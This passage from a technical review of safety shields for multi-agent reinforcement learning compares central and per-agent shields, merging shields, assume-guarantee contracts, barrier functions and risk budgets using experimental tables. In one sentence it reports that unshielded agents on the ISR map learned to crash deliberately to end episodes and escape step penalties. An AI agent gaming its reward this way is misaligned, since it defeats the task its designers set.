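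This can only be part of the explanation for the momentum task. The per-agent shields computed velocities from successive positions, while the agents reacted only to the current position. Under either kind of shield, an agent could therefore face different restrictions in situations that looked the same to it. Per-agent shields removed only the overrides that depended on the teammate's choice at that step.

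The advantage also did not reappear when Melcer and colleagues repeated the task in 2024. Teams under three versions of per-agent shields had average returns between 26.0 and 28.8, against 29.7 under a central shield, with standard errors between 2.0 and 3.8. These returns discount later rewards, so they are not on the same scale as the 2022 figures. Discounting might have changed the ranking if the agents under per-agent shields reached the goal more often but later. The evidence that per-agent shields improve learning is weak. The repeat of the grid experiment gave results similar to the original's, with returns of 29.4 to 30.1 under per-agent shields and 31.1 under a central one, a difference well within the margin of error.

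### Agents with different views

The 2022 procedure requires every agent to have the same safety-relevant information, but the 2024 method does not. For each state, the 2024 method lists all the product sets that the designer could not enlarge without allowing something unsafe, and selects one of them. An agent that cannot tell several states apart may take only the actions that the selected sets allow in all of them. The selections must therefore be coordinated across states, or an agent may end up with no allowed action.

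Suppose two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the designer fixes agent 1's action, agent 2 has no action that is safe in both states. If the designer fixes agent 2's action instead, agent 1 can match it or avoid it as the state requires. Melcer and colleagues use a solver for logic problems to find selections that work. The solver stops at the first workable selection it finds, so here too the resulting shields may be far from the most valuable ones.

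They tested the method on a task in which two agents must move at every step but can see only the squares next to them. Each agent has a flashlight that reveals the other agent up to five squares away for one step, then takes several steps to recharge. On a grid of six by six cells, the average returns were:

| Steps to recharge | Per-agent shields without memory | Per-agent shields that remember one step | Central shield |
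|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 83.7 |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 81.6 |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 |

With one step of memory, the loss against the central shield grows from 12% to 61%, or from about 10 points to 47, as the flashlight takes longer to recharge. The central shield always observes both agents, so this loss combines the effects of separate checks and limited observation. Agents that could see the full state would not need a flashlight, so the recharge time cannot affect the optimality gap V<sub>joint</sub> − V<sub>sep</sub>. The growth in the loss must therefore come from poorer information and the harder learning problem it creates. Remembering one observation recovers much of the loss, because an agent that has just seen its teammate knows roughly where the teammate can be at the next step.

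On a ten-by-ten grid, the order reversed. With a recharge time of two steps, the shields with memory averaged 57.2 and the central shield 16.9. The central shield forbids fewer joint actions, so its lower average must be due to a failure of learning. Its standard error of 14.3 indicates that its training runs varied widely.

Yang and Yoshida avoid learning problems in their main experiment, because their agents choose at random among the allowed actions. With two agents, as described earlier, a view of one cell was almost as good as a view of two, and performance collapsed only when the agents were blind. Adding a third agent changed this. All the results below are for a grid of four by four cells with nine obstacles:

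| Agents | Sight radius | All reached their targets | Shield had no safe action to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Three agents share only seven free cells, so one agent often has to know what is happening beyond its immediate neighbours. Reducing the sight radius from two cells to one lowered the success rate by about 2 percentage points for two agents and about 28 for three. The difference between team sizes is harder to interpret, because three random agents would get in each other's way under any shield. Without shields, three agents reached their targets in 3.1% of runs and collided in nearly all the others.

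Yang and Yoshida did not test a central shield, so their table measures the value of information, not the optimality gap. Their rules are also lenient, because two agents may not occupy the same cell but may swap places, which real robots in a narrow corridor could not do.

A good plan can make up for missing information. In a separate example, two blind agents start from known cells, and the designer writes a shield that prescribes three successive safe positions for the team. Both agents reach their targets, and a model checker (a program that examines every possible run) confirmed that the shield never fails. This result illustrates the known-plan argument and shows that the low success rate of blind agents depends on the type of shield as well as on what they can see.

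In Yang and Yoshida's experiment with two agents on a three-by-three grid, training did not make up for a badly designed shield. Trained agents with a crude shield did only slightly better than random agents with the same shield. Agents trained with a finer shield never collided, and they reached their targets more often than agents trained without a shield.

### Shields learned from experience

All the shields so far require a model of the environment and a written safety rule. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis instead train per-agent shields from experience. A neural network gives each of an agent's actions a score between 0 and 1, and the agent may take any action that scores above 0.5. When a joint action causes a collision, training reduces the lowest score among the agents' actions until at least one agent may no longer take its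 action, so in effect the agent whose score was already lower has to give way. Each agent's best action always scores 1, so every agent always has an action it may take.

The researchers tested this on the ISR map and on two kitchens from *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare soup in a cramped space. In all three, agents with learned shields had stopped taking unsafe actions by the end of training. On ISR, they earned more reward than unshielded agents, which had first learned to crash on purpose because a crash ended the episode and its step penalties. In the kitchens, they earned nearly as much as unshielded agents, which kept colliding. Melcer and colleagues think the learned shields may be slightly too cautious. Agents given a large collision penalty instead of a shield learned nothing useful.

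These shields allow collisions until they have learned to prevent them, so they are not sound checks. The experiments also had no central shield, so the small shortfall in the kitchens could come from avoiding collisions, from checking agents separately or from imperfect learning. At most, the result suggests that two cooks in a tight space can work under separate permissions with little loss of performance.

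### Larger teams and other safety rules

Most comparisons with a central shield stop at two agents because central shields are hard to compute for larger teams, where separate checks are likely to lose the most. Even for two agents, the collision shield that Melcer and colleagues computed in 2022 had 71,130 states before they removed duplicates and unreachable states, and the shield for the momentum task had 170,348. The researchers who developed the block shields could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on the grid maps.

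Two agents on a large map are a mild test, because a rule against collisions matters only when agents are close together. If ten agents stand at random on the open ten-by-ten grid, four or five of their 45 pairs are close enough to collide at the next step. At least one such encounter is then almost always present, compared with one state in ten for a team of two. The 3% loss from the two-agent experiments therefore gives little indication of what a team of ten would lose.

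Other safety rules, such as a shared power budget or a limit on how many agents may act at once, apply however far apart the agents are. None of these experiments tested such rules, although the calculations for budgets and for the narrow bridge predict much larger losses under them than under collision rules.

Even with two agents, a safety constraint can be impossible to enforce by checking each agent separately. Adalat and colleagues found no shield under the strict rule for three tasks, including a warehouse task in which an unloaded robot must not stay in the way of a robot carrying a requested shelf. In some positions, the unloaded robot can comply only if both robots make compatible moves at the same step, so none of its actions is safe against everything the other robot might do.

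## Shielding experiments that win joint actions back

Two kinds of change can give the unloaded warehouse robot a safe action in the positions where it has none. The robots' shields can pool their information whenever the robots come close to each other, which requires communication during the task. Alternatively, each shield can rely on a guarantee that the other robot's shield enforces, but this takes more computation before the task starts.

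### Shields that merge when agents meet

Block shields, described earlier, stop agents at the borders between blocks more often than safety requires. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) attribute this to neighbouring shields not sharing information.

Their remedy, dynamic shielding, attaches shields to agents instead of to parts of the floor. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next k steps. At every step, the algorithm groups agents that are close together and gives each group one merged shield. When a group spreads out, its shield splits. The algorithm also replaces a shield after k steps, or when an agent tries to leave the states the shield covers.

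A merged shield checks its group's actions jointly, so it can allow every safe combination of them. If the grouping is correct, agents in different groups are too far apart to collide before the next regrouping, so checking the groups separately forbids no more than checking all agents together would.

Xiao, Lyu and Dolan tested this in *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* with four agents on each of four grid maps. An agent earned 100 for reaching its target and lost 1 per step and 10 per collision. Neither block shields nor merging shields allowed any collisions, but teams with merging shields earned more and reached their targets in fewer steps. By the end of training, they needed about as many steps as unshielded agents, whose step count the paper treats as the ground truth for how quickly a team can finish. By that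 standard, a team with a central shield could hardly have finished faster on these maps.

A second test used up to twelve agents with momentum in an unbounded space, where nobody could compute block shields in advance. Xiao and colleagues compared merging shields with control barrier functions, a method from control engineering that limits how fast agents may approach danger, and with a plain penalty for unsafe behaviour. In the "spread" task, the agents divide a set of targets among themselves. In the "adversary" task, most of the agents try to reach a target while misleading an opponent about which one it is. The average returns with one of the two learning algorithms were:

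| Task | Agents | Merging shields | Barrier functions | Penalty only | Collisions with penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 4 | −77 | −75 | −84 | 1.3 |
| Spread | 8 | −112 | −118 | −119 | 10.0 |
| Spread | 12 | −129 | −138 | −141 | 38.2 |
| Adversary | 4 | −25 | −23 | −30 | 1.1 |
| Adversary | 8 | −1 | −2 | −5 | 6.8 |
| Adversary | 12 | 21 | 18 | 16 | 43.5 |

Merging shields and barrier functions both prevented all collisions. In the spread task, merging shields were 2 points behind barrier functions with four agents and 9 points ahead with twelve. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that merging stays less restrictive as the team grows. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the reported variation between test runs is about 10 points for each method with twelve agents. The comparison also lacks a central shield, so the table does not show how much of the loss merging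 recovers.

Merging requires extra communication, because a merged shield needs the position and proposed action of every agent in its group at every step. The grouping algorithm needs the same information from the whole team, so something has to collect that too. When all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single central shield and require just as much computation as one. A shared power budget would keep the shields merged permanently, because it links every agent to every other. Merging therefore suits dangers that depend on distance.

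The short lookahead also weakens the guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues object that looking only k steps ahead does not ensure lasting safety. Suppose a robot moves three cells per step towards a wall, with five free cells ahead, and can slow down by one cell per step. If it brakes now, it moves two cells, then one, and stops in time. If it coasts for one step, only two free cells are left. Even if it then brakes, it moves two cells on the second step and hits the wall on the third. A shield that looks only two steps ahead would miss the crash and allow the robot to coast.

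Xiao and colleagues offer a proof of safety at every step. It shows that agents stay in safe states while a shield is running and that the algorithm computes a new shield when the old one expires, but not that a safe action still exists at that moment. In the robot example, a lookahead longer than the time agents need to stop would fix the problem.

In the tests above, the agents had a strong brake and the shields used the true laws of motion. Xiao and colleagues then removed the brake and used a model of motion learned from 300,000 trial runs. Collisions returned, although the safety rate stayed above 90%. The shielded agents' safety rate fell by no more than 5% when the team grew from four agents to eight, while the rate under penalties alone fell by 10% in one task and 20% in the other. Because the brake was removed at the same time as the learned model was introduced, we can't tell how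 many collisions came from errors in the model.

### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid communication during the task. In their car platoon, the controlled cars follow an uncontrolled one. Once a second, each controlled car brakes, coasts or accelerates, based on its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres, and a collision halts both cars regardless of their actions. Only the last car has a valid shield under the strict rule, because any other car might be hit from behind, even if it could see the gap behind it.

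The remedy is to let each car's shield assume that the car behind will not hit it. The last car has nobody behind it, so its shield can keep a safe distance without assuming anything. The next car's shield can then rely on that, and so on up to the front. This is a case of assume-guarantee reasoning, a method that engineers developed for proving large programs correct one part at a time. Write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for "C guarantees G as long as A holds", and φ<sub>i</sub> for the promise of agent i. If

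⟨φ<sub>1</sub> and … and φ<sub>i−1</sub>⟩ agent i ⟨φ<sub>i</sub>⟩

holds for every agent i, then the whole team keeps all the promises with no assumptions about its members. To build agent i's shield, the designer deletes from the model every move that the shields for the earlier promises would block. The designer then computes an ordinary shield from what agent i can observe.

The order matters because each agent may rely only on promises that come before its own. Without an order, the argument can be circular. If two drivers each promise to keep right as long as the other does, both can drift left at the same moment without either breaking a promise.

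Computing a shield for each car separately takes far less time than computing one central shield for all of them. For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing the central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they cut the maximum gap from 200 metres to 50 to shrink the problem, the central shield took 78 minutes and the per-agent shields took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and since the cars are alike, the same shield served all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten.

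The shields also let the designer train the controlled cars one at a time. Once no car can hit the one ahead, a car's observations depend only on the cars in front of it, so training can start with the front controlled car and work backwards, in the opposite direction to the promises. Each car then practises behind cars that already drive as they will in operation.

Brorholt and colleagues measured the cost of a policy by adding up the gaps during 100 seconds of driving, so a lower cost means closer following. The last column converts the cost into an average gap, assuming one measurement per second:

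| Ten-car platoon | Cost | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Per-agent shields, random choice among allowed actions | 71,871 | 80 m |
| Per-agent shields, cars trained in sequence (best result) | 26,435 | 29 m |
| No shields, best trained policy | 16,854 | 19 m |

A single policy trained to choose all nine cars' actions together under the same shields did only slightly better than random choice, probably because it had 19,683 combinations of actions to learn about at once. The best unshielded policy drove close enough to the car ahead to risk a crash. Other unshielded policies often had costs above 100,000, mainly because each unsafe step added a penalty of 1,600.

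None of these results comes from a central shield, so they don't measure the optimality gap, but a short calculation suggests it could be large. Each car's shield still has to allow for the car ahead braking in the next second. Suppose both cars are travelling at v metres per second, and the follower coasts just as the car ahead brakes. The follower is then 2 metres per second faster, and it stays faster until both cars have braked to the model's minimum speed of −10 (in reverse). By then the gap has shrunk by v + 10 metres. At 5 metres per second, a car may therefore coast only if it is more than 15 metres behind the car ahead.

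A joint check would detect the braking before it happened and could make all the controlled cars brake together. Only the first of them, which follows the uncontrolled car, would still need a 15-metre gap. The other eight could travel a metre apart, so the nine gaps would add up to about 23 metres instead of 135. A radio message announcing each car's next action would have the same effect. The promises give every car a shield, but no information about what the car ahead is about to do.

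The second case study is a chemical plant in which ten production units pass material to one another and to two consumers. Each unit observes only a clock and the volume in its own tank, and opens or closes its inlets every half second. No tank may overflow, and the two tanks that supply the consumers must not run empty. One of these two units cannot guarantee on its own that its tank won't run empty, because its outside supplier cannot cover the highest possible demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore require every unit to guarantee that its tank won't run empty, starting with the three units furthest from the consumers, which can do so without assumptions about the other units. This is stricter than the original requirement, which allowed the other eight tanks to run empty, so it may exclude some useful plans.

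Computing the plant's shields took less than a second. Units trained in sequence under these shields reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy that controlled all the units and 291 for the best unshielded policy. A policy that controls everything could in principle copy the behavior of the units trained in sequence, so its higher cost is due to a failure of learning.

A drawback of training in sequence is that each agent minimises only its own cost. The front controlled car might brake and accelerate sharply to keep its own gap small, which could force the cars behind to leave larger gaps. Brorholt and colleagues prove that if training finds each agent's best policy and that policy is unique, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change of policy helps one agent without hurting another. Even then, another set of policies could have a lower total cost.

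The designer also has to find suitable promises and put them in an order. Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art", although the natural choice worked in both case studies.

### Promises that depend on each other

Some tasks have no suitable order, such as when two robots must make compatible moves at the same step and each needs to rely on the other. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) places methods for such cases between two extremes: treating the other process as an opponent, and letting both processes settle on one particular joint strategy. In the method between them, each process may assume only that the other meets its own specification.

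Mutual promises are sound if each agent must keep its promise at the next step whenever all agents have kept theirs so far. For the promises to fail, some agent would have to be the first to break one, and the rule forbids every agent from doing that. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses this argument for robot controllers that depend on each other. The proof proceeds one time step at a time, so it also requires that all the promises can hold at the start.

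Adalat and colleagues apply the idea to shields by testing all the promises in a contract together. They attach a small monitor to each promise, which records whether the agent has broken it. A state x of the combined model consists of the state of the environment and the state of every monitor. Post(x, a) is the set of states that could follow if the team takes joint action a in x. For any set W of states, the test defines

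T(W) = {x : no promise is broken in x, and some product set R of joint actions has Post(x, a) ⊆ W for every a in R}.

The computation starts with W equal to all states and replaces W with T(W) until W stops changing. In every state left in W, each agent has a list of actions, and any combination of choices from these lists keeps all the promises and leads to a state in W. Adalat and colleagues certify a contract if the starting state is in W and the promises together imply the team's safety requirement. Each agent's shield then allows the actions on that agent's list.

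Requiring separate lists never causes a contract to fail this test. A single joint action counts as a product set, so if a central controller could keep all the promises, agents following some set of lists could too. However, many product sets may pass, and some exclude the best joint action. Adalat and colleagues choose the one with the longest lists in total, breaking ties by the number of joint actions and then by a fixed ordering of the actions. None of these criteria depends on rewards.

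Extra promises can influence this choice. In the two-by-two example, the lists that give agent 1 priority are as long as those that give agent 2 priority, so if the contract contains only the safety requirement, an arbitrary ordering of the actions determines whether the best pair, (1,0), remains allowed. If agent 2 also promises to always pick 0, only lists that fit this promise can pass, and the longest of those allow (1,0).

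### Holding the door

In the Pressure Plate task, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a runner passes through both doors to a goal. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always have a way back through any door it has entered or passed. A direct per-agent shield would have to guarantee this for each agent alone, but one door holder cannot stop the runner from entering the other door just as its holder walks away.

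Adalat and colleagues assign each holder a promise not to leave its plate before the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield can assume the doors will stay open. The runner's promise is to keep a way back. All three promises pass the test, so the runner may go through.

Under this contract, the holders cannot leave their plates until the runner has finished. The team loses nothing in this task because the holders have nothing else to do. If they also had parcels to deliver, the contract could delay those deliveries, even when the runner was nowhere near a door.

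In Pressure Plate, ordinary shields used the substitute rule that bans the runner from both doors, so a team under them can never finish the task. The contract's gain is measured against that team.

### When contracts recover everything

Suppose a library of certified contracts contains at least one that allows every action some best safe policy π* would take. Adalat and colleagues prove that choosing well from the library then loses nothing:

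max J(π) over all contracts in the library and all policies they allow = J(π*),

where J is the team's expected return. The proof is short. Every policy that a certified contract allows is safe, so none can earn more than π*. One contract allows π* itself, so the maximum is at least as large.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the library contains a suitable contract. A contract in which each agent promises to follow its part of π* always works, but the designer must already know the best plan to write it. *Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems (Full Version)* (2021) relies on the same fact for programs that run in parallel. Each process publishes a certificate of its behaviour for the others to rely on. The method finds a solution whenever one exists, because a process can always publish its complete strategy.

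The hope is that much simpler promises will also allow the best plan, as "stay on the plate" does. Adalat and colleagues search only very short logical formulas, and they do not prove that each task has a best policy that fits one of the resulting contracts. Dewes and Dimitrova (2025), in *Contract-Based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*, build the team's objective into the contracts, which capture the coordination that agents need to achieve the best overall value whatever the external environment does.

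### Searching for contracts in six tasks

Adalat and colleagues generated candidate contracts for six tasks and tested each one before training. In the last column, a contract is stricter if its promises require more than the original safety requirement.

| Task and requirement | Direct per-agent shield | Candidates | Certified | Stricter contracts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trains on one track: no deadlock | exists | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
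| Two foragers: no failed attempt to lift food | exists | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Two controlled cars: keep a safe gap | exists | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Two route builders: keep off reserved routes | none | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Two warehouse robots: do not block a requested shelf | none | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |
| Two door holders and a runner: keep a way back | none | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Their platoon is shorter and slower than the one Brorholt and colleagues used, and direct shields could run in it. The largest search, with 12,001 candidates, produced only 22 certified contracts, while the search in the foraging task produced 390 from about a third as many. In Pressure Plate, the search considered only two candidates, so the result there is weak evidence of whether a program can discover good promises unaided.

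In the route-building task, one agent owns a reserved route but has no action that can force the other agent off it, so the other agent's shield must include a conditional promise to stay away until the owner has connected to its target. The warehouse task needed no extra promises. None of the contracts kept there is stricter than the original requirement, so certifying both robots' parts of that requirement together was enough to produce shields where the strict rule had produced none.

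During training, a program called a bandit selector chooses among the certified contracts. It runs the team under one contract for five or ten episodes and records the average return. After trying each contract, it favors those with high recent returns, and in most tasks it adds a bonus for contracts it has rarely tried. Older results count for less because the agents keep improving. The selector changes contracts only between episodes, and every contract it can choose is already certified, so a poor choice can reduce reward but does not compromise safety.

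Even if the selector tried all 390 contracts in the foraging task, at five episodes of at most 25 steps each, it would use less than 5% of the million training steps. Training under contracts also took about as long as training under ordinary shields, not counting the earlier search for contracts.

In the three tasks where direct shields could run, teams under contracts got higher returns than teams under those shields, and came close to the returns of a shielded controller that chose all the agents' actions together. Adalat and colleagues publish the returns only as learning curves, with three training runs per setting, so their results are better evidence that contracts raise returns than of how much they raise them.

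Part of the gain may also come from easier learning. Adalat and colleagues point out that a stricter contract can raise the return by solving a coordination problem. In the Climb Game described earlier, a contract that fixed each agent's part of the best pair of actions would remove the risk that kept separate learners from choosing it. The trained team would then get a higher return than with no contract, even though it had fewer joint actions available. A higher return under a contract therefore does not prove that the contract has restored joint actions that an ordinary shield would block.

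### What the promises depend on

As at the narrow bridge, each agent depends on the others' shields being in place and working, but it does not have to rely on their learned policies. A door holder stays on its plate because its shield blocks every action that would take it off, whichever action its learned policy selects.

The promises also depend on an accurate model. Adalat and colleagues assume that the model contains every state that could follow each joint action, at least as far as safety is concerned. Suppose the plates are slippery and a holder that tries to stay put sometimes slides off. If the model leaves this out, the runner can lose its way back even when all three shields work as designed. A shield for one agent can fail in the same way, but under a contract an error about one agent can also endanger the others.

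Each agent must also be able to work out its allowed actions from its observations and the name of the current contract. This can be difficult because those actions may depend on other agents' monitors. The recovery theorem assumes that every agent observes the full state, so it covers V<sub>joint</sub> − V<sub>sep</sub> but not the further loss from limited observation.

Contracts need no central monitor while the agents act, but certifying them still requires a model of the whole team. The number of states to check is the number of environment states multiplied by the number of states in each monitor, so it grows quickly with every added agent. Brorholt and colleagues avoided this growth by computing each shield from one agent's observations, which let them handle ten cars. Adalat and colleagues' six tasks each have two or three controlled agents.

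## Robots and physical control: dividing a shared limit among agents

The shields in the last two sections choose from short lists of actions, such as moving north or holding a door. But a robot's speed or a building's power draw can take any value in a range, and safety then often becomes a limit on a total, such as the speed at which two robots approach each other, a team's overall risk, or a district's electricity use. The designer has to decide how much of the total each agent may use without coordinating with the others.

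### A speed limit that tightens as robots approach

Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a line and must stay at least 1 metre apart. Let h be the gap between them minus 1 metre, so the robots are safe as long as h is not negative. Engineers call h a control barrier function if the robots can always find actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant that the designer picks. If γ is 1 per second, the robots' closing speed in metres per second may not exceed h in metres. At a gap of 3 metres they may close at 2 metres per second, and at a gap of 2 metres they may close at 1. The permitted speed falls to zero as the gap shrinks to 1 metre, so the robots never get closer than that.

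*Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) uses such functions to build safety filters for robot teams. Each robot's ordinary controller proposes an action, and the filter changes the proposals as little as possible to satisfy the condition. The paper begins with a central filter that computes all the robots' actions together, so the check is joint.

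To check each robot separately, the designer divides the permitted closing speed between them. At a gap of 3 metres, the robots' speeds v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub> may add up to at most 2 metres per second, so a fixed, equal split allows each robot at most 1 metre per second. This keeps the total within the limit, but it also blocks some safe combinations. If robot 1 would otherwise drive at 1.8 metres per second and robot 2 at 0.2, robot 1 has to slow to 1 even though their total is within the limit.

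Suppose each robot would drive at 1.5 metres per second without the limit, so their combined speed must fall by 1 metre per second. The table compares four rules by their penalty, which is the sum of the squared changes in speed. In the last column, robot 1 carries a heavy load, so each squared change in its speed counts nine times as much.

| Rule | Robot 1 slows by | Robot 2 slows by | Cost, equal robots | Cost, robot 1 loaded |
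|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot does all the slowing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Only robot 2 slows | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Joint filter | 0.5 (0.1 if loaded) | 0.5 (0.9 if robot 1 is loaded) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Dividing the shared limit into fixed halves loses nothing when the robots are identical and their desired motions are equal. When robot 1 is loaded, this division makes both robots slow down, although it would be much more efficient for only robot 2 to do so. The first rule is the most wasteful because each robot makes the whole correction on the assumption that the other will keep its speed.

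*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) replaces equal shares with shares that depend on how hard each robot can accelerate or brake. If two robots can brake at a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub>, they need a distance of v²/(2(a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>)) to cancel a closing speed of v. If they can brake at 1 and 3 metres per second squared and have 4 metres in which to stop, they can close at up to 5.7 metres per second when both brake. If the robot with the weaker brakes had to do all the braking, the limit would be 2.8 metres per second.

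One of the paper's three ways of splitting the constraint gives each robot a share of a<sub>i</sub>/(a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>), which here means a quarter and three quarters. The more agile robot gets more of the freedom when the constraint is loose and does more of the braking when it is tight. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) extends the idea to robots that steer in different ways, shifting effort away from a robot that can barely move in the direction needed to avoid a collision.

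### Choosing one robot to give way

Another way to settle a conflict between robots is to make one of them responsible for it. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation*, using 100 simulated agents that had to reach random goals in a crowded square while keeping a safe distance from one another. In the fully separate version, every agent enforces the constraint for every neighbour, guessing what that neighbour will do. In the coordinated version, an integer program (an optimisation with yes-or-no variables) first decides which agent must handle each conflict, and the agents then run their own filters.

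For each pair, the program compares how much each agent would have to change its plan to resolve that conflict alone. It minimises the total of these costs, with at least one agent responsible for every pair. The results were:

| | Fully separate | With assigned responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Time until every agent reached its goal | 22.6 s | 7.5 s |
| Total deviation from the agents' own plans | higher | lower |
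| Average safety margin | larger | smaller, still safe |
| Computing time for each agent's filter | usually longer | usually shorter |

Assigning responsibility cut the mission time by two thirds. Fully separate agents often reacted to the same conflict at once, which made their paths oscillate. However, the mission ends only when the last agent arrives, so a few stuck agents could account for much of the difference. The comparison has no filter that optimises all the actions together, so it shows how much duplicated avoidance slows the mission but not how far the coordinated agents are from the best joint result.

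A global layer with information about all the conflicts makes the assignment, and the filters' computing times do not include this step. But the simplified program has no constraint linking one pair to another, so solving it only requires choosing the agent with the lower cost in each pair. Two neighbours could find the same answer by exchanging their costs. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) takes a related approach, using auctions to assign responsibility without a central program.

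Treating pairs independently can overload an agent in a crowd. The same agent may be the one that can most easily resolve each of five conflicts, but they may require it to move in five different directions. Autenrieb and colleagues assume that every agent can still satisfy all its assigned constraints, and their simulation ignored limits on acceleration. Their safety proof also requires each responsible agent to predict behaviour from its neighbour that is at least as dangerous as what the neighbour actually does. Predicting that the neighbour will hold its speed is not always enough, because an agent that no longer has to avoid a collision may accelerate straight towards its goal.

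*MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin to each agent's constraint, in proportion to the possible error in a neighbour's predicted position. Each pair's shares add up to one, but they may be slightly unequal so that two agents meeting symmetrically don't both wait forever.

In a maze of 36 rooms, all agents reached their goals under both central and separate filters. Returns were nearly the same, at 66.6 under the central filter and 66.7 under separate filters with four agents. Violations averaged 11 per run under the central filter and 45 under the separate ones. Splitting the filter seems to have reduced safety instead of reward, but the two sets of runs are hard to compare because they differed even without a filter, with 43 violations in the central set and 74 in the separate set. Relative to these baselines, the central filter removed 73% of violations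 and the separate filters 39%.

The violations counted were coming too close to a wall, crossing a wall and leaving the maze. Each agent can check for all of these by itself, so requiring separate checks cannot explain the difference. The difference more likely comes from how the separate filters compute their corrections and how the agents affect one another's paths.

### Equal thresholds and neighbourhood thresholds

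Pairwise shares don't help when the limit applies to the whole team. *Safe Decentralized Density Control of Multi-Robot Systems using PDE-Constrained Optimization* (Niu and Notomista, 2025) studies robots that must spread over a target area while limiting their combined presence in dangerous areas, such as the edge of a fire. Because positions are uncertain, the paper represents each robot as a bell-shaped probability density over its possible positions. The team's exposure is the square of the summed densities, integrated over the dangerous areas, and it may not exceed a threshold ε.

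The standard way to split such a limit is to give each of N robots a threshold of ε/N, so that the individual limits add up to the team's limit. But overlapping clouds raise the exposure by more than the sum of their separate contributions, so each robot needs to know where all the others are to calculate its own part. Equal division therefore saves no communication here, and it wastes the allowance of every robot far from danger.

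Niu and Notomista instead let each robot consider only its neighbourhood, which contains the robot and every other robot within a set distance. A neighbourhood of N<sub>i</sub> robots gets a threshold of N<sub>i</sub>ε/N. If a robot's four neighbours are far from the fire, it can use their allowances as well as its own. Each robot also assumes its neighbours will make the most dangerous moves they can. If it can't fully offset those moves, its constraint relaxes just enough to let it take its safest action.

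When neighbourhoods overlap, two robots can each use the same part of the team's threshold. Suppose three robots have a total threshold of 3. Robots 1 and 2 are too far apart to see each other, but robot 3 is near both. Robots 1 and 2 each have a neighbourhood threshold of 2, and if each uses all of it, the team's exposure is 4, above the limit of 3. Robot 3 can see the problem but can't fix it, because it is not in danger itself. The database copies failed in the same way when each approved a withdrawal from the same balance.

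Niu and Notomista therefore add a condition that limits how much a robot may increase the exposure it shares with robots outside its neighbourhood. A robot can't check this condition while moving, because it would need to know where those unseen robots are. The designer has to tune the thresholds and viewing distance in simulation beforehand.

In a simulation, a team of 15 robots stayed within its shared limit. The robots closest to danger went first while their neighbours backed off. One robot turned away from a gap that earlier robots had used, because two of its neighbours were near danger and it had no distant neighbours whose allowance it could use. In a test with four quadcopters, two flew directly to the target. The other two blocked each other for a while, until air turbulence pushed one onto a different path. These cases illustrate lost capability, but neither test included a central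 controller to measure the loss against.

### Budgets for the probability of failure

A team may also have to keep the probability of any accident within a limit, such as 1% per mission. The usual way to split this limit relies on the union bound: the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the individual failure probabilities. If each of ten robots has at most a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 1%.

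When failures are independent, the bound is nearly exact, since the true probability is 0.996%. If the failures always happen together, for example because all the robots lose the same positioning signal, the team's true risk is 0.1%. The bound is then ten times too cautious, and each robot could have accepted ten times as much risk.

The risk limit determines how far a robot must stay from an obstacle. Suppose position errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A robot that may hit a wall with probability 1% must aim to stay 23 centimetres away. With a limit of 0.1% it needs 31 centimetres, and with 0.001% it needs 43. Dividing the same 1% among a thousand robots therefore less than doubles the distance each must keep. By contrast, dividing a power budget among a thousand robots leaves each with a thousandth of the power, and equal caps for n robots keep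 only n!/n<sup>n</sup> of the safe volume. Splitting the risk adds so little distance because large normal errors are very rare, and errors with a heavier tail would require larger margins.

Equal division can still close off routes in a tight space. Suppose one of the ten robots has to pass close to a wall while the other nine cross an open field. The designer could cut the nine robots' limits to 0.001% each and give the remaining 0.991% to the robot near the wall. The nine would then need 43 centimetres of clearance, which would not hinder them in the open. The robot near the wall would need only 23 centimetres instead of 31, which might open a route that was closed before.

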